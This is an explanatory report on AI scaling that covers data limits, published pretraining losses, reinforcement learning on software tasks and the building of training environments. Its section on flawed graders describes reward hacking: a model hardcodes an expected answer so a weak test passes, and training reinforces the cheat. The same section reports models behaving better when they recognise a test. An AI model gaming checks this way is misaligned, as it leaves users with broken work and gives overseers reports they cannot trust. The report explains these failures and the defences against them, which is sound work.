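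Companies have been moving in the opposite direction, training models that are smaller than the formula recommends on much more text so that each answer costs less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put this overtraining at up to a hundred times the recommended amount. If that means 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would produce a model with 2 trillion parameters and need about 4,000 trillion tokens, 13 times Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock. Limited text is therefore a bigger obstacle to making models that are cheap to run than to making capable ones.

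Training on the same text several times helps, but with diminishing returns. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found that up to four passes over a text lower the loss almost as much as the same quantity of new text. In their formula, four passes are equivalent to about 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes to about 10.6 times, and further passes can never raise the total much above 16 times. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition, so multiplying it by four would count some repetition twice.

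Repetition also limits how selective developers can be. Patel and Han point out that a developer who keeps only the best text has to repeat it dozens of times in a large run, which gives worse results than training on a bigger collection of lower average quality. They also expect poor text to harm large models less, because these models have enough capacity to absorb it. This expectation comes from reasoning about scale rather than from their experiments, which used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per training run.

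Synthetic data, meaning text that models write for other models to learn from, could extend the supply. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate if each generation trains only on the output of the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this collapse does not occur when developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. For a hundredfold run, the synthetic text would also need to teach the model something new. Code is a promising case because developers can run a generated program and discard it if it fails, but they can't test an essay on bridge design that way.

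From their experiments, Patel and Han attribute more of the past gains in pretraining to better data than to better model designs, so they argue that progress would stall if synthetic text added little. They did not test synthetic data, but they have no particular reason to think it would add little, and AI companies use it widely. Companies could also train on private code, recordings of people at work, images and video. These sources contain far more data than public text, but a model may learn less about engineering from a token of video than from a token of a design document.

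### What scores a given amount of compute makes attainable

A more direct approach is to skip loss and look at which test scores models have reached with a given amount of pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using existing results for about 5,000 models and their own tests of more than 2,000 others. All the models had downloadable weights, and many were different post-trained versions of the same pretrained model.

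For each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They treated this as the score a developer with good post-training could attain. The attainable scores fit an S-shaped curve well when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the compute of a typical leading model of 2025, the attainable scores were 83% on following precise instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

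Because the curve is S-shaped, the effect of a hundredfold increase depends heavily on where a model starts. If an increase lifts a score from 50% to 88% on a curve with a ceiling of 100%, a second increase by the same factor would lift it only to 98%. Those ten points can still matter a great deal to an engineer, since a tool that fails once in fifty attempts needs much less supervision than one that fails once in eight.

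Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the relationship between compute and scores stays the same over time by fitting the curves to models from one period and testing them on models from the next. On four benchmarks, which covered knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models above the predicted limit stayed within about two percentage points of the expected share. The limit for competition mathematics kept rising, so newer models achieved more with the same pretraining compute. In programming, as in mathematics, developers can check answers automatically and use them for reinforcement learning. If programming follows the same pattern, a curve from 2025 would underestimate what models can do in 2032.

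Comparing models before and after post-training supports this. On broad knowledge tests, pretrained models already scored close to the attainable score. On mathematics and instruction following, they scored far below it, and a larger pretrained model sometimes scored lower than a smaller one. After post-training, the best attainable score rose consistently with compute. More pretraining therefore seems to raise a model's potential, but for work like engineering, much of that potential becomes usable only through post-training.

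The study has two important limits as evidence about 2032. Most of its models are far smaller than those at the leading companies, and Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolating beyond the range of compute in their data. Its benchmarks consist of short questions with known answers, not tasks such as finding a fault in a large program or deciding which of a customer's requirements to drop.

### OpenAI's loss figures

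*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that AI is mostly a matter of training ever better predictors of data, which is why OpenAI wants to base safety limits on pretraining loss. OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. Code is more repetitive than ordinary prose, so the losses are lower than those in DeepMind's formula, and the formula's constants don't apply.

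The approximate values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The more exact ones come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
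| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 |

OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and longer reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and was below 0.8 by GPT-6.2 Astra.

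Pachocki said OpenAI's models became capable of transformative work in mathematics and cybersecurity when their loss fell below 0.8, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). He said a model started producing groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

The first two of these links describe what had already happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The models also received far more reinforcement learning over the same period, so a model with a loss of 0.76 and little post-training might not have produced the mathematics. Only the third link, the expectation about 0.68–0.70, is a prediction that future models can test.

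How far a hundredfold increase in compute would lower OpenAI's loss depends on the floor, the equivalent of E for this code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Suppose a 2025 model starts at a loss of 0.90 and its reducible loss falls to 44–49% of its initial value, as in the scaling law. With a floor of 0.7, the loss falls to 0.79–0.80, a level OpenAI has already passed. With a floor of 0.6 it falls to 0.73–0.75, and with a floor of 0.5 it falls to 0.68–0.70, the range in which Pachocki expects the next abilities.

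OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing each model's training compute, but it released only the losses and dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning educator Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as evidence that pretraining still works, but wished the graph showed training FLOP instead of dates.

Outside estimates suggest that compute was not the only cause. By Nesov's estimate, GPT-4.5 used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its loss was 0.034 lower. If the scaling law held and nothing else changed, loss would level off at about 0.81, and a model with 50 times GPT-4's compute would reach about 0.865. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. Unless Astra used vastly more compute than the 10²⁷ FLOP Nesov estimates for a big model of 2026, OpenAI must also have improved its data or methods, or made mistakes with GPT-4.5 that it later corrected.

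### Why loss fell faster in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the change two days after OpenAI released its figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The estimate is rough because there are so few models, and METR's range was about 4 to 10 times. At the earlier pace, the improvement from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years.

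One explanation is that OpenAI released a backlog of improvements all at once. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods and its data centres kept growing. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated methods and quickly move to larger runs. gw put the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five or six months, which is enough time for a larger run, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

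If this explanation is right, the steep line is temporary, and the long-run pace would be closer to the average since GPT-4. That average is about 0.04 a year, almost twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

Another explanation is that research has become faster, partly because AI now does some of it. OpenAI reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, and that its coding agent Codex contributed to insights about pretraining. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. But the steep fall began in February, before most of the agents' improvement. Agents may have helped sustain the faster pace, but they are a weaker explanation for why it began.

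The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test set is small. Small samples are noisy, but every model predicted the same code, so much of the noise would affect them all in the same way. A change in the training data is a more plausible source of distortion. If OpenAI started to train on a larger share of code, loss on its codebase would fall faster than loss on other text. This would still be progress for a forecast about software engineering, but weaker evidence of progress in engineering generally.

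Mowshowitz also mentions a problem with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o that has about twice as many different tokens, and may not have adjusted the losses of older models to match. A larger vocabulary divides the same code into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to about 0.96 on the new scale. OpenAI's pretraining would then have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than it appears to have, and the contrast with 2026 would be smaller. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it cannot have caused the steep fall that started two years later.

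Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, are a useful check because they come from a different company with its own test data. They are on a different scale, so only the shape of the curve is comparable. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models up to February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.237 later that year. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

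Anthropic's loss therefore fell by about 0.020 a year up to April 2026, then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, until the unreleased November model. Even this may overstate the change, since it compares an unreleased model with released ones. Among the released models alone, the decline accelerated little after April.

This pattern fits the backlog explanation best, because a backlog at OpenAI would affect only OpenAI. If faster research across the industry had caused most of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, Anthropic should have seen something similar. Anthropic's milder acceleration could still reflect some general speed-up. It also makes it less likely that OpenAI's steep fall is purely an artefact of one small test set.

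Overall capability did not accelerate nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss, and the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no comparable break in its trend. In a research note from 5 December, METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A newer model might predict text much better than earlier ones but gain less from long reasoning. Even if this hypothesis is wrong, the mismatch is a reason not to assume that a sevenfold faster fall in loss means sevenfold faster progress in skill.

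For a forecast about 2032, the dispute over the cause affects the timing more than the outcome. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss has to fall by another 0.06–0.08 to reach 0.68–0.70. OpenAI would get there in spring 2027 at the fast rate, in 2028 at the average rate since GPT-4, and by about mid-2030 at the slow rate of 2022–2025. It would probably reach that range before 2032 unless the loss has a floor close to the 0.732 that OpenAI has already reached.

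## How does reinforcement learning turn compute into engineering skill?

Reinforcement learning turns compute into engineering skill by having a model practice repeatedly on tasks that a computer can grade. With this method and longer reasoning, OpenAI improved a single pretrained model in one year by about as much as would have taken nearly four years at the pace of the best models without the method. But each further gain takes several times more compute. The compute also helps only if developers keep finding new tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, with graders that the model can't fool.

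### One software task in training

Suppose a calendar program moves weekly meetings by an hour whenever the clocks change. To turn this bug into a training task, a developer copies the program's repository (all its files) as it was before the fix and writes a short description of the problem, called an issue. The developer also collects tests, some of which fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others already pass and should keep passing, to check that the model's fix doesn't break something else.

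In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an open Nvidia model on tasks of this kind. The model works in an isolated copy of the repository without network access, where it reads files, runs commands and edits code until it ends its attempt. The grader then runs hidden tests in a fresh copy of the repository. The model earns the reward only if every test passes.

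The model attempts the same task several times, say eight. The attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random. Suppose two pass and six fail. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, scores each attempt against the others in its group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula:

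Advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean and standard deviation are those of all eight rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With two passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A pass therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and a failure has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

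The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. It also limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. Rare successes count for more, so if only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, but if seven had passed, each would have had an advantage of +0.38.

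As a model trains on many tasks, useful habits become more common. Mehta and Chen found that their trained model wrote its own test or scratch files more often. Its score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of real software tasks, rose from 86.9% before training to 92.1% after, so it failed about 40% fewer tasks. It did not improve on SWE-bench Verified, a similar test. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks like these, but they also published the disappointing results.

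### Tasks that are too hard or too long

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. When a model solves a task 25% of the time, 90% of groups contain both passes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% do. Making 64 attempts instead of eight would raise this to 47%, but would take eight times as much compute.

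Developers therefore look for tasks that a model can solve only some of the time. Khatri and colleagues left out groups of attempts that all received the same reward, and permanently removed tasks once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the performance that training eventually reached.

Long tasks are harder to learn from because a pass or failure gives at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took ten thousand tokens or a million. GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a passing attempt reinforces the model's mistakes along with its good decisions.

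Success also becomes rarer as tasks get longer. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It completes a ten-step task 35% of the time and a fifty-step task 0.5% of the time. With eight attempts per group, 97% of the groups for the short task contain both successes and failures, but only 4% of those for the long task do. Each long attempt also takes about five times as much compute. The same compute therefore produces about 120 times fewer groups the model can learn from.

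Practice on short tasks can solve part of this problem. If the model's success rate per step rises to 99%, it completes the fifty-step task 61% of the time, and that task becomes useful for training. Developers can also reward partial progress. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that checking at least three intermediate results in each attempt helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. That gain is small compared with a 120-fold loss.

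### Toby Ord's estimate

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two graphs of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Toby Ord's analysis of them in October 2025 found that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute had raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in reasoning at the time of use had raised it from about 20% to 80%. Because the slope for training was about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, a gain that takes 100 times more reasoning would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later graph for o3 fitted this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

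Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, where a hundredfold increase in compute is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Earlier research suggested that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in reasoning. Because the slope for reinforcement learning is half that for reasoning, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce the same gain.

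Ord also explained why the early gains required so little extra compute. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to total training compute. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times larger.

A hundredfold increase in training compute would therefore add less than one GPT generation through reinforcement learning alone. Suppose a 2025 model used a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If developers increased the total a hundredfold and split it evenly between the two, compute for reinforcement learning would grow 550-fold. By Ord's estimate, that would add nearly half a generation.

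One reply to Ord is that developers pay for training once but pay for longer reasoning with every answer, so a gain from training can be worth its price even if the slope is shallow. A more serious objection is that Ord extrapolated from a few graphs of mathematics scores, and later studies found that the slope changes with the model, the method and the tasks.

### Curves with a movable ceiling

Khatri and colleagues ran experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly on mathematics, and measured the pass rate on problems they had kept out of training. They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

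R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. At C_mid the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a hundredfold increase in compute, from a tenth of C_mid to ten times C_mid, takes the model from 9% to 91% of the possible gain, and another hundredfold increase adds only the last 9%.

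Developers can raise this ceiling, which makes it less of a problem for a forecast based on more compute. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% for one recipe by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Letting the model reason for longer slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model surpassed a smaller one's final performance using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The formula therefore applies only to a particular model, training method and set of problems.

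Better pretraining seems to make reinforcement learning more productive too. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, pretraining loss predicted the final performance well. The slope of the learning curve also rose roughly in line with the number of pretraining tokens. If the same holds for engineering, Ord's estimate is too pessimistic about a hundredfold increase, because the extra pretraining would also make each unit of reinforcement learning improve performance more. However, results from chess models with at most a billion parameters are weak evidence that it does.

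Other results from 2026 differ on when improvement slows. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its model MAI-Thinking-1 kept improving linearly with the logarithm of compute over many thousands of training steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the early part of two runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that added programming began to level off. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

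Over a short range, a straight line and the middle of an S-curve look almost the same. Khatri and colleagues also checked their largest run only up to twice the compute they had used to fit the curve. So neither study can settle what happens after a hundredfold increase.

### More attempts or more kinds of work

The way developers spend the compute can matter as much as the amount. He and colleagues compared three ways to expand training: more environments, more tasks, and more attempts at each task. They used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate. For software tasks and the 8-billion-parameter model, their formulas give these reductions in the part of the error that each kind of expansion can remove:

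| 32 times as many | Reduction in removable error |
|---|---|
| Environments | 74% |
| Tasks | 56% |
| Attempts at each task | 29% |

Most of the benefit of new environments came from new settings, such as repositories or apps the model had not seen before. With only a few environments, extra tasks hardly helped. In one comparison, two training runs with the same compute differed by 14 percentage points in success rate because they divided that compute differently among environments, tasks and attempts. A company that uses a hundred times more compute on its existing environments will therefore probably gain less than it hopes.

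Variety does not guarantee that skills carry over to other work. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one improved and the other got worse. More encouragingly, a model that Mehta and Chen trained on questions about PDF documents also completed 8 percentage points more tasks in a test of office automation, although it broke the tasks' rules more often. These mixed results don't settle whether developers would have to teach a model a whole job one skill at a time.

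### Models with equal loss

Comparing models built on the same pretrained base is a good way to see what post-training adds. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base.

Kaplan compared pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index in December 2026, and 机器之心 reported the figures. Losses are comparable only within each company.

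| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Among the three Claude models, most of the gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

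Epoch AI estimates that the best models without this kind of reasoning improved by about 6 points a year on its own version of the index. At that rate, a gain of 22 points would take more than three and a half years, whereas OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

Part of that gain comes from longer reasoning rather than skill learned in training. Reinforcement learning made it worthwhile for the models to reason for much longer, about 30 times longer in an early case that Ord examined, and this contributed more than better answers of the same length. Customers pay for this part of the gain every time they use the model. Benchmarks also tend to have answers that a computer can check, like the tasks in reinforcement learning, so the index may overstate the improvement in engineering work that is harder to grade.

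### New skills or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new skills or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. They often test this with pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should match the trained one given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. Training had apparently made common solutions more likely and some rare but correct ones less likely. ProRL, another 2025 study, reached the opposite conclusion after much longer training. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution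 strategies that the base model did not have.

Cheng and colleagues saw both patterns in 2026. On most mathematics tests, their trained models did better than the base models with one attempt but worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Training seems most likely to expand the range of problems a model can solve on tasks where the base model seldom succeeds.

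They also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after training, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. These methods may not have been new, because a method that the base model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues showed mathematically that a change in how often a model uses existing methods could explain both the wider and the narrower coverage.

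For engineering, the distinction matters less than it seems. An engineer can't use a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts without a way to find it among the 999 failures. If training makes the solution appear half the time, the model becomes useful for that job.

The distinction is even less clear for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It can do every step, but its chance of completing the whole task is less than one in 10³⁰. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, that chance rises to about 37%. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now complete a task that the base model would not have completed in any realistic number of attempts.

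The major mathematical results that OpenAI's models began producing in 2026 also make it hard to believe that reinforcement learning adds nothing of value. They don't settle the dispute, because those models had much better pretraining as well. If reinforcement learning mainly builds on abilities from pretraining, developers will need to improve both, as the chess experiments suggest.

### How developers make environments

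Developers could use text from across the internet for pretraining, but they have to build most reinforcement learning tasks themselves. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public project, builds software tasks automatically. It starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from about 30,000 repositories and keeps those that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then works out how to install each program. SWE-rebench runs the tests before and after the original fix and accepts the task only if a failing test now passes and nothing else has broken. About 5% of the pull requests, or 21,336, become tasks.

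Developers can also create bugs on purpose. SWE-smith has a language model add subtle errors to working code or undo earlier fixes, and keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail. This produces many tasks from a single repository, but it adds less variety than new repositories would. Private code is valuable because it provides that variety, and Kourabi and Patel believe that some companies have bought failed start-ups just for their repositories.

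Other work needs more human labour. Contractors copy websites, for about $20,000 each, so that agents can practise using them, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies. Doctors, lawyers and financial professionals write tasks and detailed marking guides for their own fields. In early 2026 more than 35 companies were selling environments, and Anthropic was buying from over a dozen of them. AI companies can reuse the environments for later models.

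*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, compares the cost of building RL environments with the cost of training on them. It estimates that one attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 in compute and that a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts. The compute for each task would then cost $10 to $1,000, so it could make sense to spend a similar amount on building its environment. A billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each.

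At these prices, a hundredfold increase in training tasks looks affordable. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. A hundred times as many would cost about $2.5 billion at $1,000 each, roughly 6% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a year. At $10,000 each, they would cost $25 billion, and companies would have to be much more selective. Finding enough suitable material is also a constraint, since 2.5 million tasks would take about 52 million pull requests at SWE-rebench's yield. Longer tasks would reduce the number required, because the model uses more compute on each one, but they are harder to build and check.

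### When the grader is wrong

Training with a flawed grader can reinforce cheating. Suppose the tests for the calendar bug check only one date. In seven attempts, the model tries to repair the time calculation and fails, while in the eighth it writes the expected answer for that date into the code. The eighth attempt passes and gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a real repair would have received. The training software then makes this kind of cheating more likely. More compute makes the problem worse because the model has more chances to find the flaw and the software has more chances to reinforce the cheating.

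Developers try to close such loopholes in advance. Mehta and Chen kept the tests hidden and ran them in a fresh copy of the repository, so the model could not read or tamper with them. When a second AI model graded a task, they told it not to accept the first model's claim that its answer met a requirement. An answer that gave two alternative values for a chart question scored zero. In simulated office tasks, an unwanted change to a company's files could cancel the whole reward.

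Even marking guides written by experts can contain mistakes. When AI agents checked the guides for GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of reading long documents, they judged 49 criteria to be broken and reworded the grading instructions for another 27. The corrections raised the trained model's score from 24.2% to 31.0%, so the errors had mostly caused correct work to be marked wrong. In training, a grader with such errors would have penalized correct answers and made the model less likely to give them.

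Large companies have to manage this problem across many tasks. Anthropic uses thousands of environments, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that intense training can amplify misbehaviour even if only one of them has a badly designed reward. The model can also learn to seek high scores in general instead of doing what the user wants. Kaplan linked faulty environments to some recently reported incidents in which models behaved in ways their developers did not intend.

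Stronger pretraining may make this easier to control. Anthropic audited four models from the same generation for misbehaviour, and the score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better.

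### Will better environments cause a sudden jump?

Mechanize, a start-up that builds software engineering environments, argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning was about to have a "GPT-3 moment". Like Douglas, it expected skills to carry over much more widely once companies trained models on thousands of varied environments instead of a narrow selection. The results of He and colleagues support the idea that variety helps, but their curves rise steadily, with no sudden jump. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in persuading AI companies to buy more environments.

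Greenblatt disagreed in 2025, mainly about the speed of improvement. He expected better environments to contribute a lot over the following year or two, but thought the existing trend already included such advances. He thought they had probably driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024. Companies that put more people and money into this work would have to take some of both from other projects that were nearly as useful.

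Greenblatt expected gradual gains from AI building its own training environments, rather than the jump some people expect, because models would help human engineers for a long time before they could do most of the work alone. He also doubted that companies would make sudden large gains by fixing badly managed training runs, as others had argued after concluding that such runs wasted much of the companies' compute. He thought the fixes were unlikely to make training more than four times as efficient, a gain he considered worth about half a year of normal progress. He allowed that a breakthrough might break the trend, perhaps once a decade.

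Reinforcement learning has already changed the trend once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. When it analyzed all models together, it found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from April 2024. Greenblatt accepted that reinforcement learning had probably made progress somewhat faster in 2025. But the index then rose in a roughly straight line, so progress sped up once and did not continue in repeated jumps.

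Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026 than their earlier trend. The company had fitted a trend of about 13.6 index points a year to its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. The score then rose from 169.9 for Claude Fable 5 in June to 179.4 for Fable 5.2 in September, a pace of about 38 points a year.

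Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, as OpenAI's had in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, suggests that both companies may have had the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later. This explanation is simpler than the one many people gave, which credited Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research.

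Neither explanation attributes the gains specifically to better environments. Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell over this period, so pretraining probably contributed. OpenAI buys environments and expert data on a similar scale, but its progress on the index did not accelerate similarly in 2026. The 2026 results count against Greenblatt's expectation of a steady trend at Anthropic, but they give little support to Mechanize's explanation for a jump.

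If nostalgebraist is right, part of the recent speed is temporary. Reinforcement learning already uses more than half of training compute, so further growth will have to come from larger total budgets or from better methods and tasks.

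## Did recent gains come from compute or from better methods and data?

Recent gains came from both, but since 2024 better methods and data have probably contributed more than larger training runs. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than a fifth of the compute that xAI had used for Grok 4 a year earlier. The exact shares are hard to establish, because companies improve their methods while they enlarge their runs, and some improvements help only in large runs.

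### How much a hundredfold increase is worth

If compute in the leading training runs grew fourfold a year, and better methods and data made each operation about 3.2 times as useful each year (80,000 Hours estimates tenfold every two years), then effective compute grew almost 13-fold a year. With methods frozen, a hundredfold increase in actual compute would equal only 1.8 years of that progress, spread over the seven years to 2032. If methods also kept improving at the old rate, the total would be about five years of progress.

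Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, 1.8 years of progress is about 25 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Extending the trend to 2032 would add almost 100 points, most of which would have to come from future improvements in methods.

### Comparing models of different ages

To separate the two causes, researchers first need a scale on which they can compare old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

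score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 12%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left release dates and training compute out of the fit so they could later check how capability related to each.

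One way to measure improvement in methods is to compare how much compute earlier and later models needed to reach the same capability. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP and scores 104 on Epoch AI's index. Microsoft's Phi-2, released two years later, scores 106 and took about 1/22 of the compute, a 4.7-fold gain in compute efficiency per year.

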